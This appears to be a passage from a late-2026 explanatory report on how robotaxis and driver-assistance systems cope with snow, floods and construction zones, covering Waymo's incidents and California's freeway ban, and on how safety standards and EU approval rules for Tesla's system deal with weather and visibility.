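Denver is the most important case, averaging about 56 inches (142 cm) of snow a year, compared with less than five inches in Nashville, previously Waymo's coldest city. Waymo's *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026) announced fully driverless public trips. CBS News' *Waymo begins offering rides in Denver* adds that Waymo was picking its first customers from a sign-up list. But on 23 November, the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reported that the company was still testing its vehicles in snow and winter driving conditions.

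*Driverless cars hit the streets of downtown Detroit* (Kast and Grainer, 2026) describes the test phase Waymo began there as fully autonomous. Tesla's robotaxis had also appeared in the city by November. In Fairbanks, Waymo is testing the Ojai and a Hyundai Ioniq in ice fog, darkness and heavy snow. RedState's *Robotaxis in Fairbanks?* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying a specialist will be at the wheel.

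By early December 2026, Waymo had a driverless public service in Denver, a snowy city, but no published report established that it regularly gave driverless public rides in snow there or anywhere else in its network. A test with a specialist at the wheel is useful preparation, but it can't show how a car with no one at the wheel performs when its sensors ice over on a busy road.

### Flooded streets

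Rain has caused Waymo more trouble than snow so far, mostly as standing water on the road. Still water hides the road beneath it, and neither a camera nor a lidar measures its depth directly. A detailed map could help estimate the depth. If the road drops by 1 m every 20 m, and the water's edge is 10 m before the lowest point, the water at the lowest point is 50 cm deep. The calculation fails if the flood has washed away the asphalt.

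On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car drove into floodwater in San Antonio, and the current swept it into Salado Creek. AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) describes the resulting recall of nearly 3,800 vehicles. Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated the software. About a month later, during heavy rain in Atlanta, one of its cars stalled in water nearly up to its headlights. Another repeatedly drove a journalist through flooded roads before stranding her. Waymo then paused service in Atlanta, Nashville and four Texas cities.

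The same problem returned in San Francisco on 18 November, when 58.7 mm of rain fell on the city centre, the most for that date since 1918. Waymo had followed the storm for hours and reduced its fleet in advance, but it stopped the service only at about 11 a.m., after cars had begun to get stuck. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* names two places where stuck cars blocked traffic. The mayor said at least five cars were stranded. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) reports that one passenger waited half an hour before remote operators moved her car to the right-hand lane.

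Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes the cars as unable or unwilling to drive through water. The difference is important for safety because a car that stops at the edge of a flood is behaving as designed, although it may block an ambulance, while one that drives in has failed to recognise the danger. The November videos show stationary cars, so viewers can't always tell which happened.

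Five days later, Waymo stopped its Bay Area service before the next storm arrived. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) lists the company's reasons as forecasts of severe rain, unusually high tides and official safety advice. The pause began at 4 a.m. on the Monday of Thanksgiving week, with no stated end. Stopping early avoids stranded cars but leaves people without the service when they may most want to avoid driving themselves.

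The cars in these failures had cameras, radar and lidar, so extra sensors did not prevent them, and one software update was not enough to stop them. Human drivers also get stuck in floods. It isn't possible to tell from these incidents whether Waymo's cars handle floods worse than people do, because there is no public figure for the miles they drive in heavy rain and no public comparison with human drivers.

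### The California freeway ban

Roadworks are an ordinary part of driving, but they can make lane markings misleading because the painted lane may lead straight into the closed area. In April and May 2026, Waymo's software failed several times to recognise ramp closures and construction zones in Arizona and California. Waymo paused freeway rides in May and recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports that the rides resumed in July.

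On 5 November, three driverless Waymos entered an active construction closure on US Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from all freeways in the state, for both testing and passenger service. The DMV called them "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered places where people were working.

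CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the November incidents came after an earlier restriction and corrections by Waymo. The ban will last until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and similar situations. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that Waymo also suspended freeway rides in its other markets but continued freeway tests with specialists at the wheel. Waymo said its encounters on Highway 101 had caused no collisions or injuries.

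Neither Waymo nor the DMV has blamed fog, dirt or disagreement between sensors. The cars may well have detected the cones and signs but misunderstood what they meant, so a fourth kind of sensor would probably not have helped. Denver7's *State law leaves Denver with little control over driverless cars* describes similar cases in Denver, where a Waymo treated a road closure sign that somebody had moved as the edge of the road, and others drove into active paving work, including wet asphalt.

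The DMV's stated reasons for the ban concern roadworks and police vehicles, so the ban doesn't support Musk's 2025 claim that conflicts between sensors were why Waymo's cars couldn't drive on highways. It is, however, some evidence against the idea that a car with more sensors needs less caution about where it drives.

### Who has to plan for a sticker?

Several standards classify these hazards by cause. ISO 21448 covers cars that work as built but misjudge the road. Under this standard, engineers look for triggering conditions, such as low sun on a dirty windscreen or a line of brine on the road, and then reduce the risk or restrict the operating domain.

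ISO/SAE 21434 covers a vehicle's cybersecurity from design to scrapping. Engineers list possible attacks, judge how much harm each could do and estimate how feasible it is. They can base the feasibility rating on the time, skill, equipment and inside knowledge an attacker needs. United Nations Regulation 155 makes this kind of work a legal requirement in the countries that apply it. A manufacturer must run a certified system for managing cyber risks before it can get a vehicle approved. In the European Union, the rule has applied to all new vehicles since July 2024.

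A sticker on a stop sign fits poorly under both ISO 21448 and ISO/SAE 21434. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, and the sticker is a deliberate attack. ISO/SAE 21434 concerns the security of a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, but the attacker doesn't touch the car, send it a message or exploit a bug in its electronics. The list of threats attached to Regulation 155 deals mostly with servers, wireless messages, software updates and physical ports, but it also includes manipulating the information a sensor collects, such as by holding a magnet near a gearbox sensor. A sticker has a similar effect, although it alters the scene instead of the sensor.

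The division between safety and security engineering is awkward when the same hazard can be accidental or deliberate. If a leaking lorry leaves a ring of salt on the road, the safety engineers have to deal with it, but if an artist pours the ring to trap a car, the task may pass to the security engineers. Each team could reasonably assume that the other is responsible.

The sensible solution is to make the safety team responsible for every altered sign and false line that could also occur by accident. Graffiti, wind and careless roadworks produce many of these, and a car needs the same safe response whether or not the change was deliberate. The security team would handle threats that only an attacker creates, such as patterns designed to exploit a particular network and the risk that a successful pattern will spread to other places. This division is a judgement about good practice, and neither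 standard plainly requires it.

### Rules on visibility and testing

UN Regulation 171, in force since 2024, covers Level 2 driver-assistance systems. The manufacturer must declare the system's boundaries, meaning the conditions in which it is designed to help, and explain how the system detects those boundaries and informs the driver. This requirement includes weather and light that weaken the sensors. The regulation leaves the boundaries to the manufacturer and the approval authority instead of setting one minimum visibility for all cars. Authorities examine the manufacturer's documents and test the car on a track and on public roads.

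This approach is flexible, since a car with radar may cope with fog that blinds a camera-only one. It also makes the result depend on how thoroughly an authority tests the declared limits. UN Regulation 157, for Level 3 lane keeping, is more explicit and requires a strategy for conditions that shorten the sensors' range, such as slowing down or handing over to the driver.

China's voluntary standard GB/T 44721-2024 set general technical requirements for automated driving systems, including that a system recognise whether its design operating conditions are met. Its successor, GB 44721-2026, lacks the "T" that marks a standard as voluntary, so compliance is mandatory. Separate Chinese standards describe track and road tests.

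The United States does not require advance approval of driver assistance, and state rules for driverless cars vary widely. Colorado's Public Utilities Commission licensed Waymo's cars as "luxury limousines" because it had no application form for autonomous vehicles. A Denver official told the city council that Waymo had ticked a box to certify that its technology was safe, and that no public official had any input. Denver cannot regulate how the cars operate, including in snow.

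### The European vote on Tesla's system

Tesla's supervised system, now sold in Europe as Tesla Assisted Driving, is a practical test of Regulation 171. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved the system in April 2026 after 18 months of tests. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, reports that RDW sealed its safety review at Tesla's request, so outsiders can't check how it tested the cameras in fog or low sun.

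In June, the Dutch authorities said that nearly 40,000 Teslas had covered about 24 million km with the system "without any relevant incidents". If that means none at all, the true rate could still be as high as one incident per 8 million km, at 95% confidence. The more serious limitation is that the cars covered this distance between April and June, when the Netherlands has little ice, road salt or low winter sun.

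The News' *Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts* summarises a Reuters investigation, which found that Tesla's own safety evidence compared cars driven by its professional engineers with cars driven by ordinary owners. The engineers' sample was too small to compare crash rates, so Tesla used substitutes such as hard braking and horn use. Seven traffic-safety researchers objected, and some called these measures poor indicators of crash danger. None of these measures would show whether the system notices a blinded camera.

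Approval for the whole EU requires votes from at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the population. Tesla Mag's *« Avec possibilité de vote »* (2026), from a site for Tesla enthusiasts, calculates that the 12 countries that already allow the system represent 28.6% of the population. Adding Germany, which has expressed support, would bring the share to 47.1%. Adding France as well would bring it to 62.4% and the number of countries to 14, still below both thresholds. Countries that already allow the system don't have to vote for EU-wide approval.

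TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish* reports that France won't authorise the system as it stands, but Tesla Mag says the government has not stated its position publicly. Sweden's transport administration objected to a setting that lets drivers exceed the speed limit, and Tesla has since capped the excess at 10%. Public debate has focused more on speeding and driver attention than on visibility, although a lower speed would also give drivers more time to react when the cameras fail.

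Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) gives 15 December as the new date for the committee's meeting. The agenda sets aside 30 minutes for the system, "with possible vote". On 1 December, the European Transport Safety Council's *Q&A* (2026) still described the vote only as possible. If the member states reject the system, the Dutch approval would lapse after six months, according to the Danish road authority, and the other national approvals based on it would also end.
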